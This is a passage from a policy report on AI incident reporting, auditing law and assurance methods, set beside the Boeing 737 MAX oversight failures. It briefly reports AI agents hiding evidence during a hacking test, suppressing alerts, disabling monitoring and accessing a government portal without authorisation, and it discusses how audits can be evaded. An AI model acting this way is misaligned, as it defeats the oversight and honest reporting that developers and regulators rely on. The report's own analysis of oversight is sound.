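The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. As in California, an official who doubts a report can question the company and refer the matter for enforcement, but has no express right to test the model.

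### The EU AI Act

The EU has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include death, serious damage to health or property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines. A company whose model is involved should send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. It should then send updates until it has dealt with the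 incident.

The AI Office can demand documents and further information. It can also evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the answers are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. This access may include source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, a power that AISI and CAISI lack.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers as well as for refusing to answer, so a company that answered the AI Office with a few blog posts would risk a large fine.

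These powers don't guarantee that officials learn the truth. The Office has to know what to ask for, and testing a model in October cannot establish what an earlier version did in June. The Office would need logs to establish that, and the company holds them. The Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market, and it is unclear how far they cover an experimental model that a company uses only for research.

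| Duty | What an official receives | How soon | Who can test its truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | A short report from the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | The attorney general, through subpoenas or a lawsuit |
| SB 53, internal use | A summary of the company's risk assessment | Usually every three months | The attorney general, in the same way |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | A short report from the company | 72 hours | The attorney general, through an investigation or lawsuit |
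| EU AI Act | An incident report, then documents on request | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and experts it appoints |

### Would these duties have brought earlier notice?

Reporting duties probably would not have informed governments about the Hugging Face incident any sooner, because OpenAI announced its role a day after it says it made the discovery. Even if every duty had applied, New York's deadline would have been 23 July, the EU code's 25 July and California's 4 August, all after the announcement. A confidential report might, however, have contained more than the announcement did.

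It is also doubtful that SB 53 applied. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for requiring a report is that the agents hid evidence of what they were doing, in a test OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that the deception revealed a greater catastrophic risk. The attack looks much more like a reportable cybersecurity breach under the EU code, but the main model was an internal research model, which may fall outside the Act.

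A deadline could have made more difference in the Medicare incident. If OpenAI learned of the access before 26 August, a 15-day limit would have expired before the company told Australia on 10 September. A five-day limit would have expired before then even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August.

But SB 53 almost certainly did not cover the incident, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk. The EU duty would depend on which model was involved and how serious the breach was. Even a prompt report would have gone to Californian or EU authorities, with no guarantee that anyone would forward it to the Australian government. Australia's own privacy law requires the organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, but it can't do so if it hasn't noticed the breach. A duty to notify the victim directly would have helped Australia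 more than any of these laws.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to report its breaches, because the harm was too small. The EU code might have required a report within five days of discovery if the models were on sale in Europe, but no deadline could have prompted a report while Anthropic was unaware of the breaches. The September chatbot episode was even less serious, and OpenAI made it public sooner than SB 53 would have required.

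OpenAI reported in October that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. SB 53 fits this event better, because the agents' behavior is close to the law's wording on models that deceive their developers. The event would be reportable only if the agents used deception and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If it met both conditions, the emergency office should have a report, and Bonta can find out whether one exists.

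### Employees who speak up

An employee may know about an incident long before any official does. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or has broken SB 53, the developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

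The law does not protect someone who takes the same concern to METR, Redwood or a journalist. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the dispute over contact with outsiders would therefore have had little protection for that contact. Their letter to OpenAI's directors is closer to what the law covers, but they would have to link their dismissal to a protected disclosure.

An engineer who had learned of the Medicare access in August might not have qualified either, because a break-in at a statistics portal probably would not count as a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law is broader on this point, because it protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of any state or federal law. Unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime. Bonta's office has publicly asked anyone with information about the case to come forward.

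The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and they protect contractors and, in some circumstances, people who go public. Staff in San Francisco may find it difficult to rely on the EU rules.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give these risk staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2023. The company prepares the quarterly report, which could still arrive too late to stop a release, but directors no longer have to wait for an executive to decide to tell them about a concern.

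## Audits required by law, and proposals for how much an audit should prove

The quality of a company's incident reports is limited by its own monitoring, and some lawmakers also want an outsider to check its work. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor. California followed in September with SB 813 and AB 1405, which set rules for auditors. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord that includes an outside audit.

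| Measure | Who chooses and pays the auditor | What the auditor checks | Who gets the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework and the Act's publication rules | The developer, with redacted copies for officials and the public | The attorney general can sue over the violations behind it |
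| California SB 813, rules due by 2028 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The risks of an AI system | The developer | No set consequence |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | The audited company | Controls needed to comply with state law | The audited company | No penalty under this law for the company |
| White House Accord | The company | Whether its controls work as intended | A committee of its directors | The committee should see that the company fixes the problem |

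### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond the Californian and New York laws that Illinois built on. The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bans a developer and its auditor from having any financial interest in each other, and bans audit fees that depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. But the developer doesn't need the state's approval for its choice of auditor, so if it dislikes one year's report, it can hire a different auditor for the next.

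The audit covers one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including how it sets thresholds and protects model weights. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own incident procedure without checking whether it told the state about an incident.

The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings the audit closer to the safety judgement itself. However, a developer has a defence for a statement that turned out to be wrong if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

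Auditors can see all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act does not expressly mention staff interviews or model tests, so an auditor who wants either will have to argue that it counts as necessary material.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may redact what they see. Another clause exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public-records requests, which suggests lawmakers expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit. The Act does not require the developer to give the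 report to its directors.

A bad report does not stop a release. If the developer broke its own framework, for example, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company the Act covers, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The report may matter more as evidence, because it has to describe each material departure from the rules and the reason for it, and the lead auditor has to sign it.

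### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

California's SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set the criteria for choosing these organisations and the procedure for removing those that, for instance, misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge market rates to the companies they assess.

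This is the only one of the four measures that is mainly about risk rather than compliance, but no developer has to use it. Each organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but does not have to report what it found at any company. A developer's main legal incentive to take part is that a court hearing a lawsuit over harm from its AI can consider an audit that met the state's standards, though the audit would not settle the case.

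AB 1405 has stricter rules about who may work as an auditor. From 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out audits of AI controls for compliance with state law must first join a public register. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own earlier work, and nobody who held a relevant job at the company in the past year may join the audit team. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

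An auditor must also tell the client about any material gaps in the evidence or access. Knowing about these gaps would help an overseer a great deal, because a clean result means much less if the auditor never saw the training records. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the audited company. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years, so a court could obtain them years later.

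Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements.

### The White House Accord

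Less than three weeks later, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement with President Trump. It creates no new legal requirement, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of directors receives reports from all of them.

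The external auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The company decides how these are meant to operate. If the company designed a monitor to catch 60% of hacking attempts and it does so, the auditor can report that the monitor operates as intended, even if 60% is far too low.

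Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. The signatories will meet to develop standards themselves, and the Accord does not specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI counts its November agreements with outside assessors towards the Accord, according to ITPro, although those agreements cover narrower questions.

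CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards. They will also "aim" to have the directors' committee review compliance by 31 January.

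The Accord's most useful feature could be that an auditor reports to directors without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's old board depended on Altman for news of the safety panel's decisions. A company that publicly said it followed the Accord but didn't could also face a claim like the one California brought against OpenAI over its safety assurances.

### How a company can pass one audit and fail another

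In a hypothetical case, a company's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model correctly answers at least 60% of 200 questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. A new model gets 104 right, or 52%. The company concludes that the model would not give a novice meaningful help, and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

A compliance auditor checks whether staff tested the right version before release, asked all 200 questions, marked the answers correctly and sent the score to the right committee. The staff did all of this, so the company passes.

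A second auditor asks whether the company's conclusion is true. She finds that staff gave the model one attempt at each question and no web search. With search and better prompts, it answers 142 correctly, or 71%. She also doubts that multiple-choice questions are a good guide to what a novice could do in a laboratory. The company's judgement fails this audit even though its staff followed the policy exactly, since the policy did not specify how hard they should try to get the model's best performance.

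A company can also fail an audit of whether it followed its policy but pass an audit of whether it judged the risk correctly, for example if it skips a required signature for a model it correctly judged to be harmless.

Compliance audits are still worth having because they need less technical expertise and their findings are hard to dispute. A compliance auditor at OpenAI in September 2026 would have asked where the company had specified the Critical standard for safeguards, which its framework required. Directors could have acted on the answer without understanding how Astra breaks into a browser.

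Penalizing companies for breaking their own policies may give them a reason to write vaguer ones. Illinois reduces this risk by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their framework, but the Act mostly lets them decide how strict the framework is.

### Brundage's four levels of assurance

The word "audited" can describe either of the checks in the example, so a reader may not know which one took place. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed a scale to show the difference. They define frontier AI auditing as using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

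The four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty. The table lists examples of deceptions that an auditor with each kind of access could expect to catch or miss.

| Level | Access | A deception it could catch | A deception it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A limited period with a particular system and some private information | A public report that plays down what the private version contains | A bad test result that the company never mentions |
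| 2 | More internal information, covering the company as well as its models | Selective reporting, by comparing a list of incidents with logs and staff accounts | Records that several people have falsified together |
| 3 | Enough access to confirm the main claims from evidence the company does not control | Falsified records, if they conflict with that evidence | A well-planned deception that also covers the independent evidence |
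| 4 | Continuous verification that allows for a company actively trying to deceive | A secret training run, or a safer model substituted during tests | Activity at a site outside the verification system |

Level 1 is close to the best existing practice, and Brundage and his co-authors recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach Level 2 in the near term. An audit at the top level would be strong enough to support a treaty between rival states, but some of the technology it requires does not exist yet.

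METR found that Anthropic's public August report understated the company's research speed-up, which shows what the lower levels can achieve. METR could find this without suspecting forgery, as long as Anthropic gave it an honest private version of the report.

The level describes how confident the auditor is, but readers can mistake it for a safety rating. A Level 4 audit could establish with near certainty that a model is dangerous. A single number can also hide uneven work. An auditor might examine a company's cybersecurity for months but accept its biology tests after reading a summary.

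### Checking a claim while keeping the evidence secret

Companies limit auditors' access partly because deeper audits expose more secrets. Cryptography can reduce this conflict for some claims. For example, a company can commit to its test results in advance by publishing a fingerprint of them, called a cryptographic hash. This is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

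Suppose a company wants to show that its model gave dangerous help in only 3 of 1,000 tests, without revealing all the conversations. It could proceed as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on the questions, the marking rules and the model version.
2. The company runs the tests and marks each of the 1,000 conversations as dangerous or safe.
3. It adds a long random number to each marked conversation and computes a fingerprint. Without the random number, an outsider could guess a short file, compute its fingerprint and see whether it matched.
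4. It combines the 1,000 fingerprints into one, and publishes that with the overall score.
5. Only then does the auditor choose 60 conversations at random.
6. The company shows the auditor those 60, with their random numbers and a few of the other fingerprints. The auditor uses them to confirm that each conversation belongs to the published set, and marks it again.

If the company had marked 50 dangerous conversations as safe, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it had mislabelled only five, the chance would be about 27%, so the auditor would need a bigger sample to detect them reliably. Nobody outside the company sees the 940 conversations left out of the sample. The company cannot swap a conversation after learning which ones the auditor wants, because the fingerprint would no longer match.

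This proves that the records existed when the company published the fingerprint and have not changed since. The result would still be useless if the questions were too easy to evade or had little to do with real attacks. The company could also have run the test 20 times in private and published a fingerprint of only the best run, or tested a safer model than the one it sells.

The method could still help with reports that companies redact. If Anthropic published a fingerprint of METR's full November report, a congressional committee that later obtained a copy could check whether anyone had altered it. Publishing the fingerprint would cost almost nothing and reveal no techniques.

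Sealed hardware could deal with the swapped model. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions, both encrypted. The chip runs the agreed test and releases only the score, with a signed statement identifying the program and the fingerprint of the model. This hides the weights from the auditor and the questions from the company, so the company cannot train its next model to pass them.

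The auditor then has to confirm that the model on sale has the same fingerprint. The method also depends on the chip being trustworthy, which is a serious weakness when the company keeps the machine in its own building. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment and physical access to a server to extract the secret keys behind such signed statements. Sealed hardware also does not prevent evaluation awareness, because the model still reads the questions.

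### What nuclear inspectors worked out

Arms-control researchers have spent decades on a similar problem. An inspector wants to know that an object is a real warhead before a country dismantles it and takes credit, but the measurements that would prove this could reveal the weapon's design.

One answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the sensitive measurement and displays only a simple result. British and Norwegian scientists built one in a joint project that began in 2007. A detector measures gamma rays from the object, a sealed computer analyses them, and a green or red light shows whether the object contains plutonium of the agreed kind. The host has to trust that the device won't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that it won't show green whatever it measures. If they build several identical copies, the inspector can pick one at random for the measurement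 and take another apart to check how it was built.

A green light does not prove that the object is a warhead, because a lump of the right plutonium in a box would also pass. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing the object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. The inspector sends neutrons through the object to a set of detectors. Beforehand, the host secretly sets each detector's starting count so that a real warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If 1,800 neutrons would reach one detector through a real warhead and the agreed total is 5,000, that detector starts at 3,200.

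A real warhead therefore produces 5,000 on every detector, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing about its shape. A fake produces different totals. The host might cheat by choosing starting counts that make the fake total 5,000 as well. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the accepted warhead and which on the object being tested. A cheating host has a 50% chance of being caught each round, so the chance of escaping five rounds is about 3%.

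AI auditors can also use random choice, but they have no equivalent of the accepted warhead, because there is no model that everybody agrees is safe and that an inspector could compare others with. A test of a model's hacking ability may also be out of date within months, whereas two warheads of the same type should still give the same reading next year.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

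Auditors still want to be hired again even when payment by results is banned. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a "giant loophole" over who audits the auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) calls for rules that protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless competitors. Both pieces come from people in the auditing business, who would gain from rules that favour established firms, but the problem they describe is real.

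The best evidence on how to reduce auditors' conflicts of interest comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

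The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment, and measuring smoke is much easier than judging a model. Still, the experiment gives Illinois a good reason to consider assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them. A developer might object that it could not then refuse an auditor it considered a security risk. To address this, the state could vet a group of auditors in advance and let a developer reject one of them for a stated reason.

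### Too few experts

Few people can judge whether a dangerous-capability test was good enough, and AI companies want to hire them. Strict independence rules further reduce the number of people who can serve as auditors. Earlier versions of AB 1405 banned auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law only bans them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

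At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, a supporter, said that businesses would not work without audited accounts, and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI. The comparison only partly supports his case, because financial auditors have detailed accounting rules to check against. The final law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

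The delay before these audit duties start gives people time to write standards and train auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most of the Illinois law takes effect a year before the audit duty. General audit firms can do much of the compliance work and bring in specialists for the rest. But if specialists spend that year helping to check signatures and publication dates, fewer will be free to test whether a safety judgement is right.

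### Cost and delay

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost the smallest company Illinois covers 1% of its revenue, and OpenAI a far smaller share. Duplicate audits for several states would be wasteful, but California tells its agency to accept equivalent work where practical. Illinois can likewise accept work done under federal rules, if those rules require an independent audit at least as strict as its own.

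Staff time and security risks are larger burdens. Every auditor who reads unredacted material could leak it, which is one reason to use fingerprints and sealed tests where they work.

A yearly audit may also come too late. If a company releases a model in February and its auditor reports the following January, the public will have used the model for 11 months, and the company may already have replaced it. A developer could share test plans and results with its auditor as they are produced, so that most of the checking happens before release. Illinois law allows this but does not require it.

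## Boeing's 737 MAX: a regulator and a board that relied on the manufacturer's engineers

Aviation regulators have faced a shortage of experts for decades, much as AI auditors do now. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it has too few engineers to check everything itself. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf, an arrangement called delegated certification.

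The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in this way on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 more. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

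Much of what follows comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after receiving an estimated 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen interviews. It strongly criticizes Boeing and the FAA, which have both suggested that the certification complied with the rules.

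### How the FAA delegates its checks

Delegates stay on the manufacturer's payroll but act for the FAA when they decide whether a system meets its requirements. The FAA should decide on the newest and most safety-critical designs itself, and review the delegates' work according to risk before it approves an aircraft.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, raising Boeing's share from about a third to 87%. The House committee took these counts from a timeline by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (2020). The share alone does not prove that the FAA delegated too much, because many tasks are routine. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

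The case for delegation is strong. An engineer who has worked on a flight-control system for years knows more about it than a visiting inspector, and regulators in other countries also use manufacturers' staff. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

The safety record also seemed to support the arrangement, though it was weak evidence about the current form of delegation. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, on more than 10 million flights a year, but the FAA had approved many of their aircraft before that form of delegation took full effect in 2009.

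### MCAS on its way through certification

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

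The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single fault could trigger MCAS in normal flight. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight.

The House committee's findings show where information about these dangers stopped.

| When | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
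| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, and found the result "catastrophic" | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, though at least four delegates knew |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agreed | The committee had no evidence that the delegate told the FAA about this decision |
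| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed | Officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual hours later did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash |
| June 2016 | A delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight | The delegate did not tell the FAA |
| August 2017 | Boeing reported to its supplier that an alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet | Boeing did not acknowledge this until after the first crash |

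The June 2013 description made MCAS look like a routine change. It had some basis, because Boeing already had a system called Speed Trim that moved the stabiliser automatically. But according to the minutes of the meeting, calling MCAS a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing therefore wanted less scrutiny while also choosing the description that would help the FAA decide how much to apply.

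Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra pilot training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, it would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement could have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

After Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, the FAA's information about it was out of date. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. Either way, FAA officials agreed to leave pilots uninformed about a system that was more powerful than the officials thought. Boeing did not reassess the redesigned system or analyse what would happen if one or more of its parts failed.

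Some of the missing facts had not reached the top of Boeing's own programme. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. He told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he directly supervised.

The FAA could have used the test result even without the details of the software. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to such a problem within four seconds, and this pilot took more than twice as long. A single pilot's response in a simulator doesn't reliably predict how airline crews will react, but the result was alarming enough to justify more tests. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018. The company told the committee that it had found no record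 of sharing those documents with the FAA and that no rule required it to.

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An audit that checked only whether they had followed that process, like the compliance audits Illinois will require of AI developers, could have passed them both.

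The FAA also made poor use of some expertise it already had. The House committee found that FAA offices communicated badly about MCAS, and that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists. In one case, they overruled specialists who objected to how the MAX's rudder cables were protected. Hiring more engineers would not have solved this problem, because managers could still have overruled them.

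### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, an internal Boeing survey found that 39% of the delegates who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Delegates with complaints may have been more likely to respond, so the shares among all delegates could be lower. But even a few intimidated delegates could be dangerous if they were responsible for critical systems.

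Less than a year earlier, Boeing had agreed to address conflicts of interest. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the two leaders of its delegation unit promised not to advocate for the company. The survey suggests this was not enough to protect the delegates below them, who still depended on Boeing for their pay and careers.

A delegate who raises a concern only inside the company may believe that colleagues will deal with it. In June 2016, Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concerns about faulty sensor readings. The committee acknowledged that delegates who failed to pass on a problem had not always broken FAA rules. A duty to report serious disagreements directly to the FAA would have helped in these cases, because delegates would not have had to persuade their colleagues at Boeing first.

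### What Delaware law asks of directors

Boeing's directors were even further from the engineering than the FAA was. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, where the law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no attempt to set up a system that reports serious risks to them, or by setting one up and consciously ignoring it.

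Shareholders who sue over such a failure have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross negligence is not enough. The shareholders usually sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company and not to the people its product harmed.

The Delaware Supreme Court made the duty more demanding in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case that arose after a listeria outbreak linked to Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* explains that food safety was "mission critical" for Blue Bell, so its board needed a reasonable system to monitor it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had followed food-safety regulations, but the court held that this did not show the directors themselves were monitoring the risk.

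A lower Delaware court applied this reasoning to Boeing in September 2021. The shareholders alleged that the board had no adequate reporting system for aircraft safety and had ignored a warning sign, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Mission Critical Board Oversight* (2021). They said the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not require managers to report on it regularly. The court let the main claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

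The court relied heavily on what was missing from the board's records. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) quotes the court's view that if the documents Boeing produced contained no evidence in the directors' favour, it could infer that none existed. The directors objected in their *Director Defendants’ Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the ruling rested on a partial record at an early stage. Boeing settled the case in November 2021, so the allegations never went to trial.

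Under the Caremark duty, directors must try to ensure that someone tells them regularly about the dangers that matter most, and must respond if the reports indicate that the company is breaking the law or that a disaster is likely. They do not have to judge whether software like MCAS is safe.

Such a system might not have revealed the flaw in MCAS, since even Teal did not know about it. But it could have brought the survey on undue pressure to the directors, who needed no engineering knowledge to understand it. The MAX stayed in service for more than four months between the Lion Air crash and the second crash, and in that time the directors could also have asked what tests Boeing had done on pilots' responses to MCAS.

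### The reforms and the door plug

Congress kept delegation but changed the rules in December 2020. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without the pilot's command and whose malfunction could be catastrophic. The FAA also gained the power to approve individual delegates. It can impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

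The disclosure rule addresses the problem most directly, because it now requires Boeing to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS. But the FAA still has to be able to judge what Boeing discloses. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, the same issue that Boeing's 2012 test had raised.

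Under the shareholders' settlement, Boeing received $237.5 million and created a committee of independent directors to oversee aerospace safety. At least three directors had to have relevant expertise, and Boeing separated the jobs of chief executive and board chair.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to seven passengers and a crew member. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair nearby rivets, then closed the plug without putting the bolts back, recording their removal or carrying out a quality inspection.

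Shareholders sued again, but Morgan Zurn, the judge who had let the earlier case proceed, dismissed this one in August 2026. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) found that the board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and received extensive reports. The board's safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024.

Some of those reports contained bad news. Employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and according to a 2023 report, efforts to stop this had "not yet" produced meaningful improvement. The plaintiffs argued that the directors had ignored dozens of red flags like this one. Zurn disagreed, because managers had described what they were doing about the problem and had not indicated that the board needed to act. She also thought many of the other warnings were too general or too loosely related to the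 missing bolts.

Her decision avoids punishing directors for asking for detailed reports. Boeing's lawyers had argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". But directors who receive hundreds of pages about routine defects can easily miss the most serious one, and the law does little to make them look for it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that bad faith remains difficult to plead even after widely reported events.

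The door plug accident is weak evidence that the certification reforms failed, because the fault was in how Boeing built that aircraft, not in the approved design. It is stronger evidence of the limits of the new board committee, which had the expertise and meetings that the old board lacked. A later FAA audit listed 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules, including quality control failures at both Boeing and its main fuselage supplier. The audit is better evidence than a single accident that serious problems had survived the reforms.

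### How far the duty reaches AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also Delaware corporations, so their directors have the Caremark duty. A court could well decide that model safety is mission critical for these companies. If so, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would help show that its directors had tried to set up a system to monitor it. But the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders who could sue, so an attorney general would be more likely to enforce its directors' duties.

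The law also gives directors wide freedom to decide how much commercial risk to take, but they may not knowingly let the company break the law. Zurn cited an earlier ruling that no Delaware court had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. This matters for AI because a company could release a dangerous model without breaking any specific safety law.

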